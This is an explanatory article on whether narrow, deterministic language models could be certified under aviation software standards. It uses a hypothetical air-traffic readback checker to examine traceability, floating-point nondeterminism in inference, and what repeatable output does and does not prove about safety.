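# Narrow, deterministic language models and safety certification

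## What does certification demand, and why do language models not fit it?

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a system meets the safety requirements for a stated use. An airliner's flight controls need it, including their software. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and nobody designed the certification rules for them. Some engineers propose making the models fit the rules by restricting each one to a single task and removing the randomness from its output. Whether that would be enough depends on what certification requires. Aviation is a useful example because its software standard dates back to 1982 and describes the required evidence in unusual detail.

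Certification is fundamentally an argument about safety. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes every form of it as scrutiny of safety claims, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Language models cause problems mainly in that reasoning, as a small hypothetical system can illustrate.

### The readback checker

When an air traffic controller gives a pilot an instruction, the pilot repeats the important parts, called the readback, and the controller listens for mistakes. Suppose the controller says, "Northair 452, descend flight level one two zero". Flight levels are in hundreds of feet, so this means about 12,000 feet. If the pilot answers, "Descending flight level one two zero, Northair 452", the readback is correct. If the pilot instead says "one one zero" and the controller misses the error, the aircraft will descend a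 thousand feet below its cleared level, perhaps to a level the controller has assigned to another aircraft.

A readback checker would follow the same exchange. Speech recognition software would turn both transmissions into text, and a language model would compare them and return "match", "mismatch" or "unclear". It should return "match" for the first exchange above and "mismatch" for the second. If it returns "unclear", the controller takes over the case. A language model is attractive here because pilots shorten and reorder what they hear, and a model trained on a great deal of text may handle phrasings that no programmer anticipated.

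### From hazards to assurance levels

Safety assessment of an aircraft system starts with the system's purpose and only later examines how it works. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for large airplanes, applicants begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list each function, work out what would happen if it stopped or misbehaved, and grade the effect. The readback checker could fail in three ways. It could return "match" for a faulty readback, raise a false alarm over a good one, or return nothing useful. The missed error is the dangerous case, and how dangerous it is depends on whether the controller still listens to readbacks or has come to rely on the checker.

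The grade then determines how often regulators will tolerate the failure condition and how much evidence they want about any software that could cause it. The amount of evidence required is called the assurance level, which runs from A down to E in DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for airborne software.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Tolerable frequency of the failure condition, per flight hour | Assurance level of the software |
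|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | About 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
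| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

DO-178C attaches no failure rate to software. The rate in the table is for the failure condition, which is something that happens to the airplane. A reader comparing the last two columns could easily conclude, wrongly, that level A software fails at most once in a billion hours. *DO-178C Guidance*, from the vendor Rapita Systems, has a similar table with a column headed "Failure rate", which could lead to the same mistake.

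### Where the billion hours come from

The FAA traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed that an airplane has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ each. Rushby reports another derivation. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours, and if none of a hundred such conditions is to occur in that time, the rate of each must again stay near 10⁻⁹ per hour. Both derivations rely on the same round guess of a hundred conditions. The FAA treats the number as an aid to judgment. Meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen, and no single failure may lead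 to a catastrophe, regardless of its probability.

The arithmetic suits parts that break at known rates. If a hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time, and a second part fails once in a million hours, the two coincide about once in a billion hours. Software fails because somebody specified or wrote it wrongly, not because it wears out, and conventional software will fail again whenever the triggering conditions recur. There is therefore no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*.

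Engineers also usually can't test every case. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems, but for complex ones the possible states may be impossible to determine or the tests too many to run. For these it uses development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and code. DO-178C sets objectives for this work. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* counts 71 objectives, 43 of them concerning verification, with fewer at the lower levels and none at level E. For the previous edition, DO-178B, Rushby gives 66 objectives at level A, 65 at B, 57 at C and 28 at D.

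Rushby also finds it odd that the severity classes come with failure rates while the objectives all concern correctness, with higher levels mostly adding more objectives. This leaves unexplained why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer. One answer, which he credits to Bertolino and Strigini and to Littlewood, is that the evidence supports a claim that the software is perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. The claim need not be certain. More assurance work makes it more probable, and that probability can be used to estimate the chance of failure. This reasoning is attractive, though it is a later reconstruction. It fits language models poorly, because a developer who measures a readback checker at 99.99% accuracy has found a failure rate but has also shown that the model is imperfect.

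### Tracing a requirement to the code

*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. At level D, the argument is mainly that the software's high-level requirements properly refine what the wider system needs from it, and that the finished code satisfies those requirements. Level C and above add a layer of more detailed requirements between the high-level requirements and the code. The argument also depends on a separate safety process having identified the right requirements, since software can meet its requirements and still do harm if they are wrong.

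Applicants document these links with trace data. If the readback checker were a conventional program, one requirement might be to return "mismatch" when the flight level in the readback differs from the flight level in the instruction. A programmer would write a comparison that does this, and a tester would write pairs of transcripts with equal and unequal levels. The trace data would link the requirement to the comparison and to the tests. A reviewer could also trace any line of code back to the requirement it implements. A line that traces to no requirement may be doing something nobody intended.

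At level A, the tests must also meet a demanding coverage criterion, which measures how thoroughly they exercise the decisions in the code. According to Rushby, the criterion serves three purposes: it makes testing thorough, it forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, since the tests have to come from the requirements, and it exposes code that no requirement covers. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, put traditional verification, mostly test campaigns and reviews, at more than half the cost of developing avionics software.

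Strictly, a checker in a control centre would come under DO-278A, a related standard for ground systems. Holloway and Graydon call it very similar to DO-178C, although the regulatory scheme around it differs.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software cuts the input into tokens and converts them to numbers. The model puts these through a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, came out of its training. At the end it has one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score marks a likelier continuation. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

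pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator chooses. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end.

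For the faulty readback, we can assume for simplicity that each of the three answers is a single token and that every other token scores too low to matter. If the scores are 2 for "mismatch", 1 for "match" and 0 for "unclear", the probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The right answer is the most likely, but the model would still answer "match" and miss the pilot's error about one time in four, even with identical input and weights. Halving the temperature cuts the chance of "match" to 0.12, and doubling it raises the chance to 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all the probability. Engineers get the same effect with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, though the output can still vary for other reasons.

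### Why the weights cannot be traced

Making a language model give the same answer every time would remove the randomness but leave a less obvious problem, which is that nobody writes the weights. A training program starts from arbitrary values, measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model's handling of flight levels is somewhere in the resulting weights, but an auditor who asked which ones implement the flight-level requirement would get no useful answer, because the same weights are also used to compare headings, recognise callsigns and do much else that the training text happened to contain.

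*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, identifies the lack of traceability as a central obstacle. It describes a trained model as one large mathematical expression whose parts cannot be traced back to a functional requirement. Developers therefore cannot use tracing to show that they have implemented everything they should have, and they cannot guarantee that the model has no behaviour that nobody asked for.

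The program that multiplies a language model's weights is ordinary software that engineers can trace line by line, but they have nothing to check the weights themselves against. DO-178C does cover data. One of the objectives that Holloway and Graydon set out is that a parameter data file, where the software has one, be correct and complete. Engineers can check an entry in a table of fuel-tank volumes against the tank, but no requirement specifies what an individual weight in a language model should be. Meeting the coverage criterion would also reveal little about the model's behaviour, because matrix multiplication follows much the same path through the code for any input. A few tests could exercise nearly every branch and leave almost all of that behaviour untested.

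Vidot and colleagues also see a difficulty in writing the requirements. For a system that recognises runways, no text could define every way a runway may look in every light and weather, so developers supply millions of images in the hope that the data will complete the specification. Requirements for the readback checker are easier to write because one sentence can state what counts as an error, but the variety of ways in which people say things remains unspecified.

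An applicant who cannot produce the evidence DO-178C requires may still have another way to comply. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one means of compliance and leaves room for others. In principle, the obvious alternative is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rushby notes that a safety case can fit an unusual system far more closely than a general standard can. He also reports unease about relying on one when its elements are novel, and gives the example of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. The review that followed found its safety case worthless. Nearly every element of a safety case for a language model would be novel.

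### The proposal

The idea of certifying narrow, deterministic language models does not seem to come from a single text, and narrowness and determinism have separate advocates. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* predicts that manufacturers will begin with narrowly defined applications that engineers can verify thoroughly. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, reports that the first certification efforts concentrate on frozen models, which stop learning before installation and may be deterministic on suitable hardware. The motive lies in the traditional standards, which, according to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), assume deterministic behaviour and verifiable logic. These sources discuss machine learning in general. Applying the idea to language models takes an extra step, because a model with frozen weights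 can still sample its outputs and so give different answers to the same prompt.

The strongest version of the proposal is to stop trying to trace the model's internals and to make its inputs and outputs so simple that tracing matters less. A readback checker takes two short transcripts and returns one of three words. Engineers can specify its inputs, its allowed outputs and the rule for which answer is right, so the model has a specification even though its weights do not. Hazard assessment also gets easier, and the FAA offers some support for this. It observes that a system can be complex inside and still fail in simple ways. For example, the potential failures of a predictive windshear system are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. The failures of a readback checker are about as easy to list.

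Determinism is then supposed to make test results reliable evidence of how the model will behave later. A model that samples its answers may catch the faulty readback today and miss it tomorrow, so a single success proves little even about that one exchange. A deterministic model that catches it will catch it again as long as the model and everything it runs on stay unchanged. Engineers can rerun recorded exchanges after an update to see which answers changed, and an investigator can replay the exchange that preceded an incident. Neither restriction would help much alone, because a deterministic general-purpose chatbot would still be answering questions that nobody could list in advance, and a narrow checker that samples could still violate its clear specification at random.

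Certification therefore depends heavily on stating where the specification applies. Engineers do this in the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions and inputs for which they declare a system fit. For the readback checker, it might cover exchanges in English at one control centre, in standard phraseology, about levels, headings and speeds, with both transmissions fully transcribed. A pilot's answer in French would be outside it. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* stresses that certification claims hold only within the declared domain, so a narrower domain leaves less to prove. According to Vidot and colleagues, the difficulty is describing the domain thoroughly enough and then showing that the collected data represent it. A reviewer can find out how a conventional checker handles "down to one two zero" by reading its code. With a language model, the reviewer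 has to hope that the tests included that phrase or something close enough to it.

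## Can a language model be made to give the same output every time?

A language model can be made to give the same output every time if the operator controls everything that affects the arithmetic. Setting the temperature to zero is not enough. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but on most servers the token scores still vary slightly between runs with the same weights and prompt, which occasionally changes which token scores highest.

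*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed when naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

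### Why the scores vary

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. As a result, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 and one of the 4s, the exact sum is 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

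Real formats keep more digits than this, but BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, keeps only between two and three. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16 the total is about 1.0078 if the machine adds the two small numbers first, and exactly 1 if it adds the 1 before the second small number. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total. Every score a language model produces depends on a great many such sums.

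The order of addition changes with the number of requests a server processes at once. Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, and a server keeps its GPUs busy by processing several users' requests together as a batch. The programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers on two processing units. When the batch holds one request, each unit adds two of the numbers, giving (a + b) + (c + d). When it holds four, there is enough work for both units without splitting any sum, so each request's numbers are added in sequence, giving ((a + b) + c) + d. The two results can differ in their last digits.

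Researchers have disagreed about how much of this is truly random. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation but finds it incomplete, because multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. According to the lab, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would return the same outputs. But users don't control what others send, so the batch size is effectively random for each of them.

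*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) largely supports the lab. In its experiments, adding other requests to the same batch generally changed a request's scores, but changing the text of those other requests never did. Batch size stopped mattering when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. A readback exchange is far shorter than that, so a checker on a shared server would be exposed to the effect.

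### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A difference in the last digits changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how close these ties are by running a small model on 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and again in FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same GPU. The outputs differed on 59 problems. At the first token that differed, the median gap between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases BF16 produced an exact tie. Where the outputs agreed, the median gap at comparable steps was about 5.9. Exact ties are common enough that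 *BlockLock* (2026), which sets out formal conditions for reproducible output, requires a fixed rule for breaking them.

Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text, so later tokens can differ too. In *LLM-42*, a Microsoft Research project, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had a model write 512 tokens in reply to each of 350 requests, first one request at a time and then under load. The two replies to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and most then differed again almost immediately.

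The readback checker returns only one token, so a change in that token can't affect any later text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) also gives some reason to expect stable output, since token probabilities vary much less when they are close to 0 or 1 than when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9. In the earlier example, the checker scored "mismatch" at 2 and "match" at 1. Du and colleagues found that scores typically shifted by about 0.026 in their experiments, so a gap of 1 would be safe but a gap of 0.01 would not. Exchanges with gaps that small would probably be the hard ones, such as those with a clipped transmission.

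Engineers could make the checker return "unclear" whenever the gap is below some threshold. A gap close to the threshold could still land on either side of it, so the answer would still vary, but the variation would be less harmful. The answer would flip between "match" and "unclear" instead of between "match" and "mismatch", and the controller would sometimes have to handle an exchange that the checker could have dealt with.

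### The same bits, text or meaning

"The same output" can mean different things. Output is bit-identical if every score agrees to the last binary digit. Identical text is a weaker requirement, since small changes in the scores usually don't change which token is chosen. Identical meaning is weaker still. The thousand texts about Feynman diverged where some said Queens and others said New York City, and both are correct because Queens is part of New York City.

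Yuan and colleagues tested four models under greedy decoding in twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. With one reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before answering, over 90% of the responses to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On a harder set of 30 problems, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the set-ups was about 9 percentage points in BF16. That is a large variation, even though one changed answer in such a small set moves the score by more than three points.

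A model's text often varies between runs without changing the final answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. This is a slight problem for certification, because two test campaigns could report nearly the same accuracy even though the model got different problems wrong.

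How often a change in text changes the meaning also depends on the task. When Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on programming tasks, one model produced the same tokens only 26.2% of the time, but its programs had the same test outcome 97.6% of the time. On mathematics problems, the same model's final answer changed between right and wrong in 19% of cases. For the readback checker, any change in the text changes the decision, because each of its three answers has a different meaning.

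### What repeatability costs on a shared server

A batch-invariant kernel fixes this directly by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote a set of these kernels, and all thousand texts about Feynman came out identical when it used them. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, have since added deterministic modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang mode, which builds on the lab's work.

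A fixed order is slower because the kernel can no longer adapt to the amount of work. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process eleven requests together, only one of which needed repeatable output. Switching on the deterministic mode slowed the other ten as well, and the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their own system generates text in the ordinary way, then recomputes recent tokens in batches of a fixed shape. If the results differ, it goes back to the last matching token. Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels, process each prompt on its own, and then pad every batch to a constant size with dummy entries. Xin and colleagues fix the choice of kernel, which otherwise depends on the batch.

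| Method | What stays fixed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | The order of addition inside each kernel | 42 seconds for 1,000 short texts, against 26 normally |
| Recomputation and rollback (Gond and colleagues) | The batch shape used for recomputing | Grows with the share of requests that need repeatable output |
| Padding (Zhao and colleagues) | The batch size during generation | 32.6 milliseconds for one generation step, against 19.4 normally and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels |
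| Fixed choice of kernel (Xin and colleagues) | The kernel and its settings | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM |

These figures come from different models and workloads, and each team was testing its own method. Still, the slowdown seems to have shrunk quickly, and speed is no longer a strong argument against repeatable output. The guarantee in the last row holds only for one installation with one set of tuned values, and the user has to supply batch-invariant kernels. Xin and colleagues also found that engineers can't tell from the source code which kernels agree bit for bit, so they have to measure it.

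Higher precision also helps, because it makes rounding errors smaller and so less likely to exceed the gap between two tokens' scores. Yuan and colleagues report that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32, but up to 3.4% of responses still diverged. A researcher comparing models may accept that rate, but it would contradict an applicant's claim that the output never varies.

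Cankaya suggests leaving the server as it is and recording one extra whole number at each step, the batch size. Anyone with that record and the same hardware and software can recompute the output exactly. He also built a program that reproduces the results of several NVIDIA GPUs, bit for bit, on an ordinary processor. An accident investigator could use such a record to replay an exchange, although the original answer would still have depended on how busy the server was.

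### Hosted services

Customers who reach a model over the internet control very little of this, because the provider chooses the GPUs, kernels and batch sizes. As Thinking Machines Lab points out, hosted models still vary at temperature zero. Some no longer offer the temperature setting or any other way to request greedy decoding. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, tells its customers that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature and two related sampling settings. According to the documentation of Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, part of a programming library, the same applies to later Opus models and to Claude Sonnet from version 5.0.

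A service can also change while the customer's program stays the same. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns that default temperatures differ between providers and may change over time, which can silently alter the behaviour of any program that does not set the temperature. According to OpenRouter's guide, the service ignored a customer's choice of reasoning effort for newer Claude models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the choice on to Anthropic. The same request could therefore be handled differently before and after that date.

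Requesting a model by a dated name gives some protection against a change of version, but the hardware, serving software and load can still vary. A dated name is therefore not a sound basis for claiming repeatable output. An applicant would do better to hold the weights and run them on its own machine, particularly if a regulator has to approve each update.

### A dedicated machine

A readback checker on its own computer in the control centre would avoid most of these problems. If it handles one exchange at a time, the batch size is always one. Cankaya repeated runs with the same GPU model, software versions, number format and number of GPUs sharing each calculation, and the results were identical to the last bit except with one kind of kernel. Different cards of the same GPU model also gave matching results, so replacing a failed card with another of that model should not change any answers.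 *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that changing the number of GPUs that share the calculations can change the answers.

Software that runs language models often caches its intermediate results for the opening of a prompt to avoid recomputing them. Xin and colleagues found that this can affect how the additions are grouped. A checker would probably begin every prompt with the same instructions, so caching would be attractive, but the first exchange after a restart might then get slightly different scores than an identical later one. Engineers can turn caching off or make sure that the saved results are always present.

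A busy centre has several controllers speaking at once. It could give each a separate machine, queue the exchanges, or pad every batch to a constant size, as Zhao and colleagues do. The speech recognition software must also be repeatable, because an investigator who replays a recording needs the same transcript and the same verdict on it.

Integer arithmetic could remove the rounding problem, because adding whole numbers is exact. The order of additions then makes no difference as long as every total fits in the space available. A signed 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so the designer has to specify what happens to 127 + 1. If the hardware caps the total at 127, order matters again. Calculating 127 + 1 − 1 from left to right gives 126, but doing 1 − 1 first gives 127.

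Many models labeled "integer" use integers only to store their weights and convert them to floating point for the calculation. In Cankaya's experiments, the only true randomness came from some of the kernels that do this conversion. These kernels let parallel processing units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the same model on the same machine gave different scores between runs. Another kernel for the same stored weights was fully repeatable. Engineers therefore have to check which kernel runs, even when a model is labeled "integer".

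### Matching the trained model

Converting weights to integers also changes the model. More generally, the program engineers test during development is rarely the one they install, because the installed version may use another number format, compiler or processor. The installed version can give the same output every time and still disagree with the model that passed the tests. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, proposes a way to show that the disagreement is harmless.

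Let f(x) be the correct output for an input x, f₁(x) the output of the trained model and f₂(x) that of the installed one. Then

|f(x) − f₂(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f₁(x)| + |f₁(x) − f₂(x)|

If the requirements allow an error of 0.10 and the trained model's largest error on the test data is 0.07, the installed model's output may differ from the trained model's by up to 0.03. If the trained model's largest error is already 0.10, the installed model must reproduce its output exactly.

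When a model chooses among answers, engineers apply the same reasoning to the answers' scores. If installing the readback checker shifts no score by more than 0.05, the top answer can change only where the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other. Suppose the trained model got 9,990 of 10,000 test exchanges right, and the top two scores were that close in four of those 9,990. The installed model then gets at least 9,986 right.

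Valot and colleagues describe four levels at which the two versions can match. The loosest specifies only the mathematical formulas. The second adds the number formats, and the third adds the order of every elementary operation. The strictest, at which the outputs match bit for bit, also specifies the hardware and the compiler, because a compiler can change the rounding by keeping an intermediate result in a more precise register or by combining a multiplication and an addition into one step. Reproducing a training program's behaviour this closely takes a lot of work, and that work applies to only one version of the program.

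The looser levels are easier to achieve but leave more to prove. Valot and colleagues calculate the difference between the two models over a dataset, so a measured limit of 0.05 applies only to the exchanges in that dataset. To extend it to every exchange the checker might receive, engineers would need to prove a limit on the rounding error itself.

### Time and memory

A model that gives the same output every time can still take too long to produce it. Cankaya notes that the GPU's internal scheduler reacts to memory delays, the state of the caches, clock speed and overheating, all of which vary between runs. Engineers of safety-critical systems want a worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long a program can take on particular hardware. A rarer combination of conditions may take longer than any test run, so the longest time seen in testing is not such a limit.

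The amount of work is easier to bound than the time. It depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes. A model that writes freely may stop early or continue for a long time. For one reasoning model that Yuan and colleagues tested, the length of the response to a single problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across the twelve set-ups. A checker that accepts at most 200 tokens and returns one has a known maximum for both work and memory, so engineers can reserve all the memory it needs before it starts.

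Some methods for repeatable text make the timing worse. In Gond and colleagues' scheme, more than half of the requests finish without going back, but a few go back several times, so the load affects the delay but not the text. Xin and colleagues' software stops with an error if a condition for its choice of kernel fails. This prevents an inconsistent answer, but the system around the checker would have to treat the missing answer as "unclear".

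There is much less evidence on timing than on repeatable output. Lynx Software Technologies, which sells software for avionics and defence, says certifiable AI requires bounded execution timing and predictable memory behaviour, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Lynx offers LYNX MOSA.ic.AI deployment platform for mission-critical environments* (2026). The company presents its new platform for processors and GPUs as a way to meet these requirements, but the article is a product announcement and contains no timing measurements.

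### Conditions for repeatable output

The same input produces the same bits, and therefore the same text, when all of these conditions hold:

- The weights are frozen and stay in one number format.
- The model receives exactly the same tokens, including any fixed instructions.
- The program uses greedy decoding with a fixed rule for ties. Sampling also works if the random numbers come from a recorded seed that belongs to the request.
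- The processor model and the number of processors sharing each calculation stay the same.
- The serving software, numerical libraries, compiler and kernels stay the same.
- No kernel adds numbers in the order in which parallel units happen to finish.
- The batch size is constant, or neither the kernels nor the choice among them depends on it.
- Caching and the division of the prompt into parts are the same on every run, or the kernels give the same result regardless.

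Predictable timing has conditions of its own:

- The input and output have maximum lengths, and the program reserves its memory in advance.
- The program never goes back to recompute tokens, or engineers have set a limit on how often it can.
- Engineers have established a worst-case execution time on the hardware that will be installed.

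## What does repeatable output prove about safety?

A readback checker that meets the conditions for repeatable output will repeat its wrong answers as reliably as its right ones. Whether such a checker is safer than one that samples depends on which exchanges it gets wrong and how often they come up.

### The failure rate with and without sampling

Let P(x) be the probability that the next exchange the checker receives is x. Together, these probabilities make up the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. Let e(x) be the chance that the checker answers x wrongly. The failure rate in use is then

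F = Σₓ P(x) e(x)

where the sum runs over every possible exchange. If the checker samples, e(x) is one minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer. With greedy decoding, e(x) is 0 if the right answer scores highest and 1 if it does not, so F is simply the total probability of the exchanges that the model gets wrong.

Suppose there are only two exchanges, A and B, and two possible answers, "match" and "mismatch". The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B. A sampling checker gets A wrong 40% of the time and B wrong 60% of the time. A greedy checker always gets A right and B wrong.

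| Traffic | Failure rate with sampling | Failure rate with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% A, 90% B | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Removing the randomness can therefore raise the failure rate or lower it, even though the model has not changed.

In practice, greedy decoding will usually be more accurate than sampling. If a model gives its three answers probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 across a set of exchanges, and each answer is right about that often, greedy decoding is right about 67% of the time. Sampling is right 0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09² of the time, or about 51%. That figure is a weighted average of the three probabilities, so it can never exceed the largest. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) reports that Phi-4, a small model, wrote out tree-structured expressions with 35.7% accuracy under greedy decoding and 13.9% at a temperature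 of 1. Accuracy fell much less on the simplest expressions than on the deeply nested ones, so a checker that returns a single word might gain less from greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding also treats all mistakes alike. If the model gives "match" a probability of 0.55 and "mismatch" 0.45, it returns "match", even though missing an error is far worse than raising a false alarm. Engineers could require a much higher probability before the checker returns "match", and its output would still be deterministic.

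### Errors that repeat

Suppose the same faulty exchange occurs 20 times a year. A sampling checker with a 5% chance of missing the fault will miss it about once a year on average. A greedy checker will miss it either never or all 20 times. Engineers call an error systematic if it recurs whenever the same conditions arise. Systematic errors are easier to notice and fix than occasional ones, but they defeat some common safeguards until someone fixes them.

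Repeating a check can catch a fault that a sampling checker missed the first time. If each independent answer has a 5% chance of missing the fault, the chance that three answers all miss it is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A greedy checker gives the same answer every time, so repeating the check can't catch a fault it missed at first.

A second copy can also catch errors. If two copies run side by side and any disagreement goes to the controller, an error gets through only when both are wrong. If they sample independently, the chance of that is Σₓ P(x) e(x)². With equal amounts of A and B, this is 0.26, compared with 0.50 for a single copy. Two greedy copies still fail half the time because they always agree.

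Conventional software has the same weakness, and UK air traffic control suffered from it on 28 August 2023. The system that prepares flight plans for controllers received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The route involved two places abbreviated DVL, Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software confused them, calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and disconnected itself to keep bad data away from controllers. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but it ran the same software and received the same plan, so both systems were down within about 20 seconds.

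The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces this to a lack of software diversity, which lets one error cause a "common mode failure" in both systems. Reconnecting the system did not help, because the plan was still at the front of the queue and stopped the software each time. The system had processed over 15 million plans without encountering this combination of circumstances. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

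That software detected an impossible result and stopped, and the investigation by NATS, the company that runs the system, found that no safety incidents followed. But a checker that wrongly returned "match" would raise no alarm, and an identical backup would return the same wrong answer.

### Small changes in wording

Determinism guarantees repeatable output only for identical inputs, and radio exchanges seldom repeat word for word. Callsigns and levels change, pilots vary their phrasing, and speech recognition may transcribe the same words differently. How the checker handles a slightly different transcript therefore matters more than whether it repeats its output for an identical one.

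*Code Roulette* (2025) illustrates the difference with models that write computer programs. At temperature zero, the models produced nearly identical code when they received the same prompt five times. Typing errors in the prompt quickly changed the code, while synonyms and paraphrases changed it less.

Paraphrases can matter a good deal in other tasks. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings, using deterministic decoding. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, but the results on individual questions were much less stable. GPT-4.1 got 94% of a set of school mathematics problems right in their original wording, yet its results conflicted between wordings on 15% of the problems. On a set of factual questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had exactly the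 same accuracy whether the researchers counted its result on the original wording or its most common result across all wordings. The two results differed on 23% of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, but human annotators agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92% to 98% of the pairs they checked, and a stricter automatic check did not change the conclusions. Larger models were generally more consistent, and the 13 models tested included none of today's strongest. However, a checker that runs on its own machine might well use a small model like some of those in the study.

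Smaller edits have smaller effects on average. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed accents or apostrophes from French questions or added typing errors, changing at most about a tenth of the words. Six models scored a fixed list of answers, with no sampling. Average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points at the higher level of editing. On one arithmetic question, Qwen3-14B chose the right answer, 300, when some of the accents were missing and a wrong answer when more were missing, although the numbers in the question stayed the same.

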